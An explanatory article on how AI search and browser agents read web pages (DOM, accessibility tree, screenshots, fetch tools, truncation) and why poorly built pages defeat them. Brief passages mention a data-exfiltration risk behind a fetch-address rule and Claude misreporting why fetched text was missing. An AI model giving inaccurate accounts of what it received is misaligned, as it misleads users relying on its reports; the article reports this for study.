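# Why AI search agents fail on poorly built web pages: accessibility markup, text in images and the limits of retrieval

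## What does a web page contain besides what people see?

AI agents that use the web are programs in which a language model, an AI system trained to read and write text, answers questions or carries out tasks using web pages. The model usually receives text extracted from the page's code, a tree of labelled elements, a screenshot, or some mixture of these, rather than the page as a person sees it. Each of these leaves something out. Little is lost when a page is carefully built, but on a poorly built page, the agent's version can omit a fact shown in large type on the screen or give no name for a button that any visitor would find.

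Long before AI search agents existed, browsers produced machine-readable versions of pages for assistive technology, the software and hardware that many disabled people need to use a computer. Most of the vocabulary for describing badly built pages therefore comes from web accessibility, the field of making pages usable by people with disabilities.

A search agent answers a question by querying a search engine and fetching pages, usually as text. If someone asks when a clinic opens on Saturdays, the agent searches, downloads one or two promising results and writes an answer without clicking anything. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes one version of this process, in which a Claude model finds a page with a search tool, a server retrieves the page's text, and the model writes its answer from that text. A browser agent opens pages in a real browser and clicks, types and scrolls to complete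 a task, such as booking the Saturday appointment. Google's *A developer toolkit to make your website agent-ready* (2026) makes the same distinction between "agents searching the web" and "agents using the web". One product can do both jobs, but different page defects matter for each. For example, the lack of a usable date picker may prevent a browser agent from booking an appointment but doesn't affect a search agent.

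### How a browser builds a page

A web page starts as a file of HTML, the markup language developers use to write its content and structure. The file is plain text with tags: `<h1>` opens a main heading, `<p>` opens a paragraph, and `<img>` marks the place of an image and gives the address of the image file. MDN's developer guide *Populating the page* explains that the browser requests the page, the server sends back HTML, and a parser starts turning the first chunk into a tree before the rest has arrived. This tree is the Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's live representation of every element on the page. Nesting in the HTML becomes branching in the DOM, so a link inside a paragraph becomes a node beneath the paragraph's node.

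The HTML usually points to other files, which the browser also fetches. These include images and style sheets written in CSS, the language that sets colours, sizes and positions. They also include scripts written in JavaScript, the programming language that browsers run. Scripts matter most for what follows because they can change the DOM. A script can add a paragraph, delete a form, or fill an empty box with figures requested from a server. On some sites, the first HTML file is nearly empty and JavaScript builds the content in the browser, which is called client-side rendering. A few seconds after a page opens, the DOM can therefore hold a lot of content that was not in the HTML file the server first sent.

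To draw the page, the browser works out which style rules apply to which elements and combines them with the DOM into what MDN calls a render tree, which leaves out anything styled with `display: none`. The browser then computes the size and position of every box, a step called layout, and turns the boxes into pixels, which is called painting. A paragraph and a photograph of a paragraph both end up as pixels, but the DOM contains the paragraph as a string of characters and the photograph as an image element with a file address.

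Alongside the picture, the browser builds an accessibility tree. This is a reduced tree for assistive software that gives the role, name and state of each element it exposes. W3C's *Accessible Name and Description Computation 1.2* (2026), a draft from the World Wide Web Consortium, which publishes many of the web's technical standards, describes it as a "parallel structure" to the DOM. It is tempting to think of it as the DOM with the clutter taken out, and for simple pages that is nearly right. But Chromium's *How Chrome Accessibility Works*, an explanation by the project behind Google's Chrome browser, shows that the DOM and the page's layout both feed the tree, with some odd results:

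- The numbers in a numbered list have nodes in the accessibility tree although they have none in the DOM, because the browser generates them as it applies the styles.
- A sidebar that the developer has marked `aria-hidden="true"` disappears from the accessibility tree and stays on the screen.
- A developer can move an element to a different parent in the accessibility tree while its place in the DOM stays the same.

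The accessibility tree also includes some elements that nobody can see. According to the W3C draft, an element remains in the tree even if it sits off the edge of the screen or behind another element. The picture and the tree therefore each contain things the other lacks. Text that a script adds late appears in both, because the browser updates the accessibility tree together with the DOM, as MDN explains.

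A page open in a browser therefore exists in three forms: the DOM, the accessibility tree and the rendered picture. *Build agent-friendly websites*, by Kulikowski and More, lists roughly the same three views for agents: raw HTML (in which they include the DOM), the accessibility tree and screenshots. It adds that modern agents combine them. This applies to agents that use a browser. A search agent that fetches text may have none of the three, since it can work from the HTML file alone, without a browser to run the scripts or draw the page.

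### Roles, names and states

Screen readers, which speak a page aloud or send it to a braille display, depend on the accessibility tree more heavily than any other software. When the user reaches a button marked OK, for example, the screen reader may say "OK button". As Boxhall, Gash and Kearney describe in *The Accessibility Tree*, the browser exposes the tree and the screen reader turns it into speech. When the user gives a command such as "click", the screen reader passes it back to the browser, which carries it out on the original page. They compare the tree to a web page from the 1990s, with a few images, lots of links, and perhaps a field and a button.

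An element's role is the kind of thing it is, such as a button, link or heading. Its accessible name is the text that identifies it; a link with the text "Read more" has the name "Read more". A state is a condition that can change, such as whether a checkbox is checked. MDN's *Accessibility tree* adds an optional description for when the name is too short, as when a table needs a sentence about what kind of information it holds. In an example from Boxhall and colleagues, a screen reader can report a properly labelled checkbox's role as checkbox, its state as checked and its name as "Receive promotional offers?".

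Names can come from several places, and browsers follow a fixed procedure for choosing among them. An image's name usually comes from its alt text, a written substitute that the developer puts in the image element's `alt` attribute, as in `<img src="dog.jpg" alt="Brown dog asleep on a sofa">`. Google's *Text Alternatives for Images* gives an example of an image that doesn't need a description: a magnifying glass inside a button that already contains the word "Search". The developer should give this image an empty `alt=""` so that screen readers skip it. If the developer leaves the attribute out instead, the browser has no instruction either to describe the image or to ignore it.

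Developers get much of the accessibility tree automatically when they write semantic HTML, which means using elements for their meaning. `<button>Book room</button>` is semantic, unlike a `<div>`, a generic container with no meaning, styled to look like a button. Boxhall and colleagues illustrate the latter with a box that reads "Give me tacos". A screen reader cannot identify it as a button, and keyboard users cannot use it without further work by the developer. A real `<button>` has its role and keyboard behaviour built in, and developers can still style it however they like.

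HTML has no element for some interface components, such as a collapsible tree of folders. W3C's *Accessible Rich Internet Applications (WAI-ARIA) 1.2* (2023), which gives that example, defines ARIA, a set of attributes that add or override roles, names and states where plain HTML does not supply them. For example, `<div role="button">` appears in the accessibility tree as a button instead of a generic container. The role changes the tree but not the DOM's structure, and the developer must still write the code that responds to a click or a key press. W3C therefore treats ARIA as a supplement and advises using an ordinary `<h1>` rather than a `<div>` with a heading role. Version 1.2 remains the finished standard, and W3C's *Accessible Rich Internet Applications (WAI-ARIA) 1.3* (2026) is a working draft.

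### The accessibility standard

Organisations judge whether a page is accessible against the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the W3C standard. According to W3C's *WCAG 2 Overview*, version 2.2 has 13 guidelines under four principles (perceivable, operable, understandable and robust). The guidelines have testable success criteria at three levels, A, AA and AAA, of which AAA is the most demanding. For example, an informative image fails criterion 1.1.1 if it has no alt text or other text alternative.

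W3C published WCAG 2.2 in October 2023. The International Organization for Standardization approved it two years later, which enables more countries to adopt it formally, according to W3C's *WCAG 2.2 Approved as an ISO Standard* (2025). Version 2.2 adds nine criteria to those of 2.1, and a page that meets it also meets the earlier versions. Older versions stay in force, and according to the W3C overview, the European standard most organisations use to address the European Accessibility Act still relies on 2.1.

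All of this was done for human readers. Google's *Accessibility for agents* acknowledges this but still recommends accessible design to people who want agents to use their sites, because a missing label can block both a blind visitor and an agent.

### An invented clinic page

The clinic web page below is invented to illustrate these differences, but its four defects are common.

```html
<h1>Our clinic</h1>
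<h2>Opening hours</h2>
<img src="img_0417.jpg">
<h2>Prices</h2>
<div id="prices"></div>
<h2>Appointments</h2>
<div class="date-picker" onclick="openCalendar()">Choose a date</div>
<button class="calendar-icon" onclick="showFreeSlots()"></button>
<script src="load-prices.js"></script>
```

The clinic's opening hours are in a JPEG photo of the notice on its door, and the image has no alt text. A script requests the prices after the page opens and puts them in an empty container, so they are not in the initial HTML. The date picker is a generic container with a click handler, a script that runs when someone clicks it. The last item is an HTML button that opens a list of available appointments, but it contains no text, and the style sheet adds its calendar icon as a background.

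| Item on the page | Sighted person | Screen reader | Plain text fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours in a JPEG | The hours | The file name, or nothing useful | No hours |
| Prices loaded by a script | The prices, after a moment | The prices, after a moment | The heading "Prices" with nothing under it |
| Date picker made from a `<div>` | A box that opens a calendar | The words "Choose a date", with no role to mark them as a control | The words "Choose a date" |
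| Button with only an icon | A calendar icon | "Button" | Nothing |

The entry for the JPEG is uncertain because products differ. W3C's *Techniques for WCAG 2.0* (2014) reports that when an image has no text alternative, some assistive software uses the file name and some does not, though this file name would not help. For the date picker, the nearest documented case is a checkbox that a developer has built from a generic element and an image. *Techniques for WCAG 2.0* lists this as a failure because nothing identifies it as a checkbox and nobody can operate it from the keyboard. For the icon, Google's *Buttons do not have an accessible name* confirms that screen readers announce such a control only as "button".

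The last column assumes a tool that does not run scripts. Anthropic says, for example, that its own fetch tool does not support pages that JavaScript renders dynamically. Such a tool would get five short lines from the clinic's page: "Our clinic", "Opening hours", "Prices", "Appointments" and "Choose a date". A tool that ran the script first would also get the prices, but still not the opening hours themselves.

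## What does a search agent receive when it fetches a page?

The five lines of text that a plain fetch gets from the clinic's page are the result of several steps. A search engine first has to list the page. A fetch tool then downloads the HTML, and some tools also run its scripts. Software extracts the text or converts it to Markdown, a plain-text format that marks headings, lists and tables with symbols. It cuts off anything over a length limit and passes the rest to a language model. The clinic's prices can disappear at any of these steps, and the text the model receives often doesn't show which one removed them.

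### Search results

A search engine answers queries from an index, a stored collection of pages that an automated program, the crawler, has downloaded. For each result, the agent usually sees a title, an address and a short extract (snippet), which it uses to choose what to open. If the crawler does not run scripts, the clinic's prices are missing from the index too, and a search for them may never bring up the clinic.

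Some agents cannot get around a failed search by guessing a page's address. Claude can fetch only addresses that the user has supplied or that earlier searches and fetches have returned (Willison, 2025), so it cannot try `/prices` on the clinic's site just because the prices are likely to be there. Anthropic set this rule for security, because an attacker could otherwise trick the model into sending private data out inside an invented address.

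Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, measured how much goes wrong around this stage. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they generated multiple-choice questions from that day's articles on six regional BBC news services and put them to six commercial chatbots with web search switched on. The chatbots answered 88.1% of the 2,100 questions correctly on average, and the best four each scored above 90%. On one day's questions, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71% when the chatbots had to answer in their own words instead of choosing from options.

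The researchers then classified the 1,497 errors. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot had retrieved nothing relevant, or too little. In another 32.7%, it had found a source on the right topic that gave different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indian sailors at 7% of the world's merchant seafarers, but the chatbots answered from English-language sources that put them at 10–12%. Only 3.3% of the errors came from misreading the correct source.

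These categories are rough. Three language models assigned them, and all three agreed on only 54.5% of the errors. "Retrieval failure" covers both pages that never appeared in the search results and pages that the tool opened but could not read, so some of the 38.8% may belong to later steps. The BBC was also an easy case in one respect, because other outlets often carry the same facts, while a small clinic's Saturday hours may appear only on the clinic's own website. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC and still answered 90.4% of the questions correctly.

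Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested page-finding more directly in *Needle in the Web*. They took three facts from an article, replaced the names with words such as "someone" or "somewhere", and asked AI systems to find one page that mentioned all three. Many scored below 35% on the 663 queries. The researchers chose sites such as Wikipedia and CNN partly because their articles were well structured, so poor markup is unlikely to explain much of the low scores.

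### Fetching the file and running its scripts

A download can fail for reasons that a human visitor would never notice. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025) traces a fetch in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The tool first checks with an Anthropic server that the domain is allowed, then downloads up to about 10 MB. It follows redirects within the same host, but if the page has moved to another host, it only returns the new address, and the model has to make a second call to get the page. The length of the address can also matter. *Can AI Agents Actually Use Your Website?*, a July 2026 test by WordLift, which sells AI-visibility software, found that one product's fetcher rejected an address of 277 characters but accepted one of 244.

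A successful download can still lack the prices. Suppose the clinic's developer replaces the empty prices container with a table, writes the header row in the HTML and leaves a script to add the other rows. A visitor sees a full price list. A tool that does not run scripts passes this to the model:

```
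## Prices

```

The server has reported success and the table is valid, so nothing signals an error. The model might answer that the clinic publishes no prices, which is false, or look for them on another site. Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted* describes a real case in which even more content was missing. Anthropic's tool fetched a long programming tutorial but returned only the title, a preview notice and the placeholder of a dropdown menu. The instructions for each programming language were in tabs that a script had to fill. In this case, Claude correctly worked out why they were missing.

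It is hard to establish which tools run scripts. According to Anthropic's documentation, its web fetch tool does not. Glaser's *Fire Your Fetch Tool* found that OpenAI's public documentation did not make clear whether web search in Codex, the company's programming agent, runs them. Other accounts are second-hand. According to *The Agent-Broken Web*, an episode page from the web podcast No Hacks, only Google and Apple among the major AI companies run JavaScript when they read sites. That claim is partly about crawlers, and a company's crawler and its fetch tool may work differently. For example, Google's search crawler can render a page in advance even if Gemini, Google's chatbot, does not render it when a user asks about it.

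WordLift tested AI products directly, using a page with one code in the initial HTML and another that appeared only after a script ran. The codes changed for every attempt. Meta AI found the HTML code in all three attempts and the script's code in none, which is consistent with a tool that doesn't run scripts. ChatGPT and Claude never reported the script's code either, but their results are harder to interpret because each found the HTML code at most once in three attempts, so something else was going wrong. Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity found neither code.

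WordLift also found that several products' "browser" modes behaved like text fetchers. Antigravity, an agent program that runs on the user's computer and can use a browser, read the plain code every time but failed all three script checks. Only WordLift's own agent passed any of the script checks, and it passed two of the three. This was a small test by a company with a product to sell, but it shows that a "browser" label is weak evidence that scripts will run.

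Browser agents avoid this problem because they run the clinic's script, which fills in the rows. An assistant may fetch text for a quick question and open a browser for a longer task, so it could miss the prices in the first case and find them in the second.

Some fetch tools run scripts only when the first result is too short. TinyFish, a web-agent company, describes a tool that retries a page through a rendering service if the cleaned text is under 500 characters. This would probably retrieve the clinic's prices, because the page's five lines are far below the threshold. But if the clinic added a few paragraphs about its staff, the text would pass 500 characters and the tool would return the empty table without retrying.

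A website's owner can fix this with server-side rendering, in which the server puts the content into the HTML before sending it. *Can AI read your website?*, a May 2026 scan of the top 1,000 sites by ModPageSpeed, a website software vendor, found that bbc.co.uk delivered its content this way but bbc.com did not. Apple's and Discord's sites use a lot of JavaScript but scored well because their first HTML file already held the content.

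### Extraction and conversion

The downloaded HTML contains menus, style rules and scripts as well as the text the reader wants. Claude Code converts it to Markdown with the Turndown library. This kind of conversion keeps headings, links and table cells but drops size, colour and position. If the clinic crosses out its old price using only a style rule, the model receives both prices and no sign of which is current. The photographed opening hours are still missing after conversion.

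Facts that a developer added for machines can disappear too. Many sites include JSON-LD, a block of structured data that gives search engines facts such as a product's name and price in a fixed format. The block sits inside a `<script>` element even though it isn't a program, and WordLift found that several extraction tools deleted every script element, including the JSON-LD. Adding the clinic's prices as structured data may therefore help a search engine but not the agent that fetches the page, so an ordinary HTML table is a safer place for them.

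Extraction can also leave too much in. Agent Ecosystem Testing, a public project that measures what agents' web tools return, ran Anthropic's fetch tool on a short documentation page and got 25,925 characters. The first heading came at character 21,009, after menus, image links and product listings that made up 81% of the result. On a longer page, such boilerplate made up 97.5%. The site's Markdown copy of the short page had 6,024 characters, with the first heading at character 314.

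### Truncation

Boilerplate matters because fetch tools cut long pages. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token adds expense and processing time. Claude Code keeps the first 100 KB of converted text, according to *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools*. It cuts from the end regardless of importance, so a price list at the bottom of a page is removed before a menu at the top.

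The limit in Anthropic's separate fetch tool for developers is less clear. Agent Ecosystem Testing saw it stop at 20,696 characters on one page, though the tester had set no limit. But the same tool returned all 25,925 characters of the short documentation page, so a fixed cap of about 20,700 characters can't be the full explanation. Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Platform Comparisons* gives the limit as roughly 20,700 characters "and/or" 100 KB of rendered content, which doesn't settle how the limit works. If the lower figure had applied to the short page, the text would have ended 313 characters before the first heading, and the model would have received only boilerplate.

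### The model's reading

In Claude Code, the main model often does not read even the shortened page. According to Anthropic's reference for the tool, quoted by the web-scraping company Zyte, a small, fast model answers a prompt about the page, and Claude usually receives only that answer. This saves tokens but makes the result depend on the prompt. If the prompt is about the price of a consultation, the small model may leave out a line further down the page about a price increase next month.

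The model that writes the final answer is also unreliable at describing what it received. In one of the fetch tests, a page lost text both because it needed JavaScript and because the tool had truncated it. Claude attributed the whole loss to JavaScript, and Agent Ecosystem Testing found the truncation only by examining the raw output. Claude also estimated that boilerplate made up 60–65% of the short documentation page, when a character count gave 81%.

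Dachary Carey designed the Agent Reading Test to get around this problem. Each of its ten tasks sends an agent to read web pages and answer questions. In one task, the content comes after more than 80,000 characters of inline styling (style rules written into the HTML file). Carey puts canary tokens in the pages. These are distinctive strings that an agent can report only if it received the part of the text that contains them. According to the extracts from Carey's essay that skybrian reposted, the tokens account for 16 of the 20 points. A scoring form checks the agent's reported strings against a known list, so the agent does not have to judge how much it read. A person awards the other four points for the quality of the agent's answers.

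Carey also considered how the agent would understand the exercise. An agent that believes someone is evaluating the documentation has less reason to attempt "heroic workarounds" than one that believes its own abilities are being tested. These would hide the failures the test is meant to find. Carey thought a perfect score was unlikely.

The styling task is harsh but realistic. If a converter treats 80,000 characters of style rules as text, the rules use up about four-fifths of Claude Code's 100 KB limit before the content starts. Agent Ecosystem Testing found that Claude Code had failed entirely on the short documentation page because of its inline styling, while Anthropic's fetch tool for developers returned the same page without the styling. A page that one Claude product can read may therefore be useless to another.

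### Prices on business software sites

*Where AI agents get stuck on your site* (Indig, 2026) reports a larger test of the whole process, covering 100 business software products. Indig ran it with David Kaufman, the founder of Siteline, a company that tracks AI traffic to websites, and published the results in the newsletter Growth Memo on 13 July 2026. For each product, agents had to find the pricing and features, the integrations with other software, and the security and compliance information. They attempted each of these three tasks five times, for a total of 1,500 runs, and had to find the official site themselves. They could answer from the vendor's own site in 79% of pricing runs, 93% of integration runs and 92% of security runs.

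Indig gives three reasons for the failures on pricing. The first is opacity, which means that the vendor publishes no price or describes its packages only vaguely. In the second, machine-readability, the price exists but the agent cannot confidently extract it because of scripts, calculators, screenshots, PDFs or ambiguous tables. Access friction covers failed fetches, rate limits, blocking and unreachable pages. When agents could not get what they needed from the vendor, they often fell back on third-party sources:

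| Pricing runs | Share that fell back on a third-party source |
|---|---|
| Vendor disclosed no real price | 45% |
| Vendor showed a numeric price | 18% |
| Agent met an access error | 77% |
| Agent met no access error | 17% |

The first row has little to do with how the page is built, because no markup can reveal a price that the vendor keeps private. In the other 55% of those runs, the agent usually reported, correctly, that the buyer had to contact sales or that the vendor gave no concrete price. The 18% in the second row comes closest to measuring unreadable prices, but it is imperfect because an agent can read a price and still cite a comparison article. The rows also overlap, since a run on a site with a visible price can meet an access error, so the figures do not show how much of the fallback each cause produced. Access errors did the most damage when they occurred, but they occurred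 in only 7% of all runs.

Kaufman's earlier benchmark, published on 18 June 2026 and reported in detail by the marketing news site PPC Land, tested an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the pricing task alone. It covered 100 products in 534 runs, and 30% of the runs hit an access error. The easier tasks in the July study can't fully explain its lower rate. Even if all its access errors had occurred in the pricing runs, the rate for those runs would have been only 21%. The tools, the products or the definition of an error may have changed between the two studies.

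In one of the June runs, the agent had a problem much like the clinic's empty table. It opened the pricing page of Zendesk, a customer support platform. The page loaded, but a script built the price table and the agent received no plans. A page comparing the plans also failed. The agent then took its figures from two blog posts on other sites. The run took 53 seconds and cost $0.51. For Linear, a project management tool, the agent read four plans from one page in 17 seconds for $0.11.

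The benchmark listed no access errors for Zendesk, even though 60% of the content in its runs came from third parties. The benchmark counts a page that loads without its prices as a success. Kaufman's report names JavaScript as the main obstacle, and the Zendesk run shows how it can be one, but the figures do not show what share of the failures it causes. The agent's reasoning mentioned JavaScript or rendering problems in 13% of runs, which the benchmark did not count as errors.

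A third study, by the business newsletter Growth Unhinged and its partner Profound, which sells AI-visibility tools, looked at 100 leading private cloud companies. Of these, 77 had public pricing pages. Bots could read 57 of the pages in full, but on ten, at least 40% of the text was hidden from them. Readability was not enough to make a page the main source. Across 7,675 answers from six AI products in July and August 2026, the company's own pricing page was the first citation in only 12%, and no company's page came first in a majority of the answers about it.

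Profound had the same defect on its own site. On 25 June it moved its prices from a script into the initial HTML, so a tool that reads only that HTML can now find them. Visits from the bots that fetch pages for citations rose by 13% from one week to the next, but this is one site with no comparison group, so the rise may have had other causes.

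## How does an agent that operates a browser perceive a page?

Even when a browser has run the clinic's script and loaded the prices, the agent's language model receives only a converted version of the page. A program between the model and the browser, which developers call a harness or a driver, turns the page into text, an image or both. It also turns the model's reply into clicks and key presses. Whether the agent can find something on the page depends on the form this program produces.

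### Observing, acting and observing again

Google's *Computer use*, a guide to operating a screen with the company's Gemini models, describes a loop of four steps. The application sends the model the user's request and a screenshot, and the model returns an action, such as a click. The application carries out the action in the browser, then takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model. The loop repeats until the task ends. To book an appointment, an agent might need one pass through the loop to open the calendar, another to pick a day and a third to check that the page accepted it.

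*Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop mathematically. The page has a state *s*, and the model receives only an observation, *o* = Ω(*s*), where Ω is the function that produces the text or image. Because Ω discards information, two different pages can produce the same observation. For example, if Ω keeps only text, a "Choose a date" box that opens a calendar produces the same observation as a plain line with the same words.

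Earlier observations help too. With GPT-5.1, adding the previous four observations raised the success rate from 55.8% to 58.8%, but the input for each step grew from about 6,700 tokens to 26,000. Sending only what had changed at each of the last nine steps gave the same 58.8% with under 14,000 tokens per step.

Some tools reduce the number of turns by allowing several actions in each one. With Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, Claude can click a search box, type a query and press Enter in one reply. The application runs the actions in order and stops at the first failure, because Claude planned the later actions assuming the earlier ones would work.

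### The DOM as text

A harness can write out the whole DOM as HTML after the scripts have run, giving each element a number so that the model can refer to it. *TimeWarp* (2026), an evaluation of web agents, uses an attribute called `bid` for this. In that format, the clinic's page would look roughly like this:

```html
<h1 bid="3">Our clinic</h1>
<h2 bid="4">Opening hours</h2>
<img bid="5" src="img_0417.jpg">
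<h2 bid="6">Prices</h2>
<div bid="7" id="prices">Consultation: £40</div>
<h2 bid="8">Appointments</h2>
<div bid="9" class="date-picker" onclick="openCalendar()">Choose a date</div>
<button bid="10" class="calendar-icon" onclick="showFreeSlots()"></button>
```

If the model replies `click('9')`, the harness looks up element 9 and clicks it. Researchers use the term "grounding" for this step of tying the model's reply to something in the browser.

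The model can identify the date picker as clickable because the developer wrote `onclick` into the tag. Many sites attach click handlers from a separate script instead, so the handlers don't appear in the element's HTML. The model would then have to infer that the element is clickable from the class name `date-picker`, and couldn't do so if the name were less descriptive. The photographed opening hours are missing in either case.

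The DOM also takes up many tokens. Pages in WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks on the business platform ServiceNow, run from 40,000 to 500,000 tokens each. Developers therefore prune them, but it is hard to know what to keep. In *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (2026), Enomoto and colleagues took successful runs and searched for the smallest set of HTML details whose removal made the agent fail. A detail could be an element's text, its tag or one attribute. On WorkArena the set averaged 1.93 details, and in 80% of cases it was a single detail. Text mattered most on a second benchmark, WebLinx, while tags and attributes mattered more on WorkArena, so a pruning rule that works on one site may fail on another.

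Careful pruning takes time as well. One method, which uses a language model to plan the next action and choose keywords, took 28 seconds to prune a WorkArena page. A small program that the researchers had tuned to WorkArena took a tenth of a second. With this program, each of the agent's steps was 2.2 times faster, but the agent kept only 84% of its original success rate.

### The accessibility tree

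The accessibility tree is much shorter. In the tests reported in *Read More, Think More*, it averaged 6,720 tokens per step, against 56,653 for HTML. A typical text version of the clinic's tree would be:

```
[3] heading 'Our clinic'
[4] heading 'Opening hours'
[5] image ''
[6] heading 'Prices'
StaticText 'Consultation: £40'
[8] heading 'Appointments'
StaticText 'Choose a date'
[10] button ''
```

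Here too, the agent selects elements by number, but the date picker no longer has one. BrowserGym, a toolkit many researchers use to run web agents, removes generic containers that have no properties of their own, as *Region4Web* (2026) explains. The words "Choose a date" remain as static text that the agent can't click. The calendar button keeps its number but has no name, so the model must guess its purpose.

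Removing containers can also hide which items belong together. Suppose the clinic lists three doctors, each in a box with a "Book" button. Without the boxes, the model gets one flat list and has to work out from the order which button belongs to which doctor. *Region4Web* keeps containers that have at least two branches with visible content. It also adds the file address to images that have no name, but this would not help with the clinic's photo.

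Other harnesses filter differently. The one in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) marks clickable nodes, so it might keep the date picker, but it drops nodes that are hidden, off-screen or covered by other elements. Two products that both "use the accessibility tree" may therefore give their models quite different lists of nodes.

### Screenshots and coordinates

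A screenshot agent receives a picture of the viewport, the part of the page on screen, and replies with a position. Gemini gives positions on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, whatever the screen size, and the application converts them to pixels. On a 1440 by 900 pixel screen, the grid position (450, 120) becomes pixel (648, 108).

The browser clicks whatever is at that point, so the element needs no role, name or number. The clinic's date picker works as well as a real button would. The picture also shows the prices, the calendar icon and, if the photo is sharp enough to read, the opening hours.

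A screenshot doesn't show anything below the viewport, the address behind a link or the choices inside a closed dropdown. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) notes that a screenshot agent may have to scroll before it can select a button that a DOM or tree agent already has in its list. The DOM or tree agent loses this advantage if its harness leaves off-screen elements out of the list, as Anthropic's browser tool does unless Claude asks for them.

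Coordinates can go out of date between the screenshot and the click. If a cookie banner loads and pushes the date picker down by 60 pixels, the click lands on something else. In sample code from OpenAI, the driver checks immediately before clicking that the point is still inside the intended control. Anthropic advises developers to prefer element references where the tree is usable, because a reference stays attached to its element when the layout moves.

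In the GPT-5.1 runs, adding a screenshot to the accessibility tree raised the input by only about 700 tokens, to 7,446. Anthropic, however, tells developers that reading a typical page's tree often uses fewer tokens than a screenshot. Both may be right, because WorkArena's pages are unusually large and companies count image tokens differently.

### Numbered screenshots and other hybrids

A harness can draw numbered boxes on the screenshot around the elements it identifies as interactive, a technique called set-of-marks. The model replies with a number, and the harness looks up the matching element. *Whose Agent Are You?* cites WebSurfer, the browsing agent in Microsoft's Magentic-One research system, which combines these marks with the accessibility tree. The model's input is roughly the size of a screenshot plus any list of element names sent with it.

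With numbered controls, the model doesn't have to estimate coordinates, but the method depends on how well the harness detects controls. On the clinic's page, the calendar button would get a number, but the date picker might not. An agent that can act only by number then couldn't click the date picker, even though it is clearly visible in the image.

A looser hybrid gives the model both a tree and an unmarked screenshot. In Anthropic's browser tool, Claude can read the tree, which lists elements in the form `button "Search" [ref_4]`, and click by reference. When the tree has no useful entry, Claude can take a screenshot and click by coordinate. For the clinic, Claude could read the prices from the tree, then use a screenshot for the opening hours and the date picker. The tool's definitions add about 6,600 tokens to a request before Claude reads any of the page.

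### Page features that go missing

| Feature | DOM text | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click handler on a generic container | Container and text; the handler only if it is in the tag | Usually the text, often with no role | Whatever the styling suggests |
| Canvas drawing | One canvas element | Often nothing useful | The drawing |
| Frame from another site | The frame's address | Often nothing useful | The frame's contents |
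| Long list that loads only visible rows | Loaded rows | Loaded rows | Rows on screen |
| Menu that appears on hover | The menu, if it is already in the DOM | Usually nothing until it opens | Nothing until it opens |

Many charts, maps and drawing programs use a canvas, an area where a script paints shapes directly. A bar in a chart drawn this way has no element of its own, so the harness cannot number it. *Vision Mode* in Playwright, Microsoft's browser-automation toolkit, exists largely for such cases. It lets an agent click by coordinate in a tool that otherwise relies on the accessibility tree.

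A frame embeds one page in another. If the clinic uses an outside company's booking form, the form may be in a frame with its own DOM. A harness that reads only the clinic's document then misses the form. A screenshot includes it, but the application still has to identify which frame a click belongs to.

Long lists cause trouble for every kind of agent. A clinic's site might have 400 free appointments but, to save memory, keep only the 15 on screen in the DOM and replace them as the user scrolls. An agent that reads only the first 15 rows could conclude that the clinic has nothing free on Saturdays. Scrolling reveals more rows but may invalidate the references the agent collected earlier.

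The DOM may contain a hover menu while the style sheet hides it. A DOM agent can then pick a link from the menu and get an error when it clicks, because the browser isn't displaying the link. Anthropic's tool includes a hover action, but Claude has to infer that a menu may be there before using it. Google's advice to developers describes sites with complex hover states and shifting layouts as "functionally broken for agents", according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Tells Developers To Build For AI Agents, Not Just Humans*.

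### Booking a date at the clinic

Suppose a user wants an appointment on Saturday 12 December. A screenshot agent clicks the box, and a DOM agent can click element 9 because the element's click handler is in its tag. A tree agent that receives only "Choose a date" as static text may get stuck immediately or try the unnamed button instead.

After opening the calendar, the agent still has to choose the right day. If the developer also built the days from generic containers, a calendar showing December and January gives a tree agent the text "12" twice, and the agent has to use the order of the text to tell the months apart. A screenshot shows the two months clearly separated, but each day is a small target. Opening the calendar also changes the DOM, which can invalidate element references from the previous reading. In Anthropic's tool, the application should then return an error, after which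 Claude reads the page again.

A standard date field avoids most of this:

```html
<label>Appointment date <input type="date"></label>
```

The tree now has a named field with a reference. Anthropic's tool can set the value of a form element directly, so Claude could enter the date without opening the calendar. It can't do that with the clinic's `<div>`, which has no value to set.

### What current products use

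Makers' documentation from the second half of 2026 describes a mixture of approaches:

| Tool | What the model receives | How it selects an element |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's browser use tool | Accessibility tree, screenshots or both | Reference or coordinates |
| Anthropic's computer use tool | Screenshots | Coordinates |
| Google's Gemini computer use | Screenshots | Coordinates |
| OpenAI's ComputerToolset | Screenshots | Coordinates |
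| OpenAI's BrowserToolset | Page text and a list of controls | Reference |
| Microsoft's Playwright tools for agents | Accessibility tree, with optional screenshots | Reference, with optional coordinates |

What an agent receives from a page can depend on the developer's code as well as the product. With BrowserToolset, the developer writes the driver that reads the page. In OpenAI's example, a form for making visitor badges, the driver returns the page's text and a hand-written list of two controls. A carelessly written driver could omit a button even if the page labels it correctly.

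OpenAI has also changed its advice. In June 2026, its *Computer use* listed code execution as one of three options. By late November, the company was recommending it for GPT-6 Astra. The model writes a short script to operate the browser. The script can search the DOM, repeat an action or return a screenshot, so one agent can use several kinds of observation in a single task.

OpenAI said in *Publishers and Developers* that its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, used ARIA roles and labels to interpret pages. But according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, OpenAI set 9 August 2026 as the date for closing Atlas and moved its browsing features to the ChatGPT desktop app and a browser on OpenAI's servers. The earlier statement does not establish how those replacements read a page.

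Search Engine Journal's *How AI Agents See Your Website (And How To Build For Them)*, which treats Atlas as current, argued that the industry was converging on the accessibility tree. Google's screenshot-based tool and OpenAI's move to code make that doubtful. The article also quotes a Perplexity paper on the company's Comet browser that describes tree snapshots "with selective vision", which suggests a hybrid approach.

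### Text or pixels?

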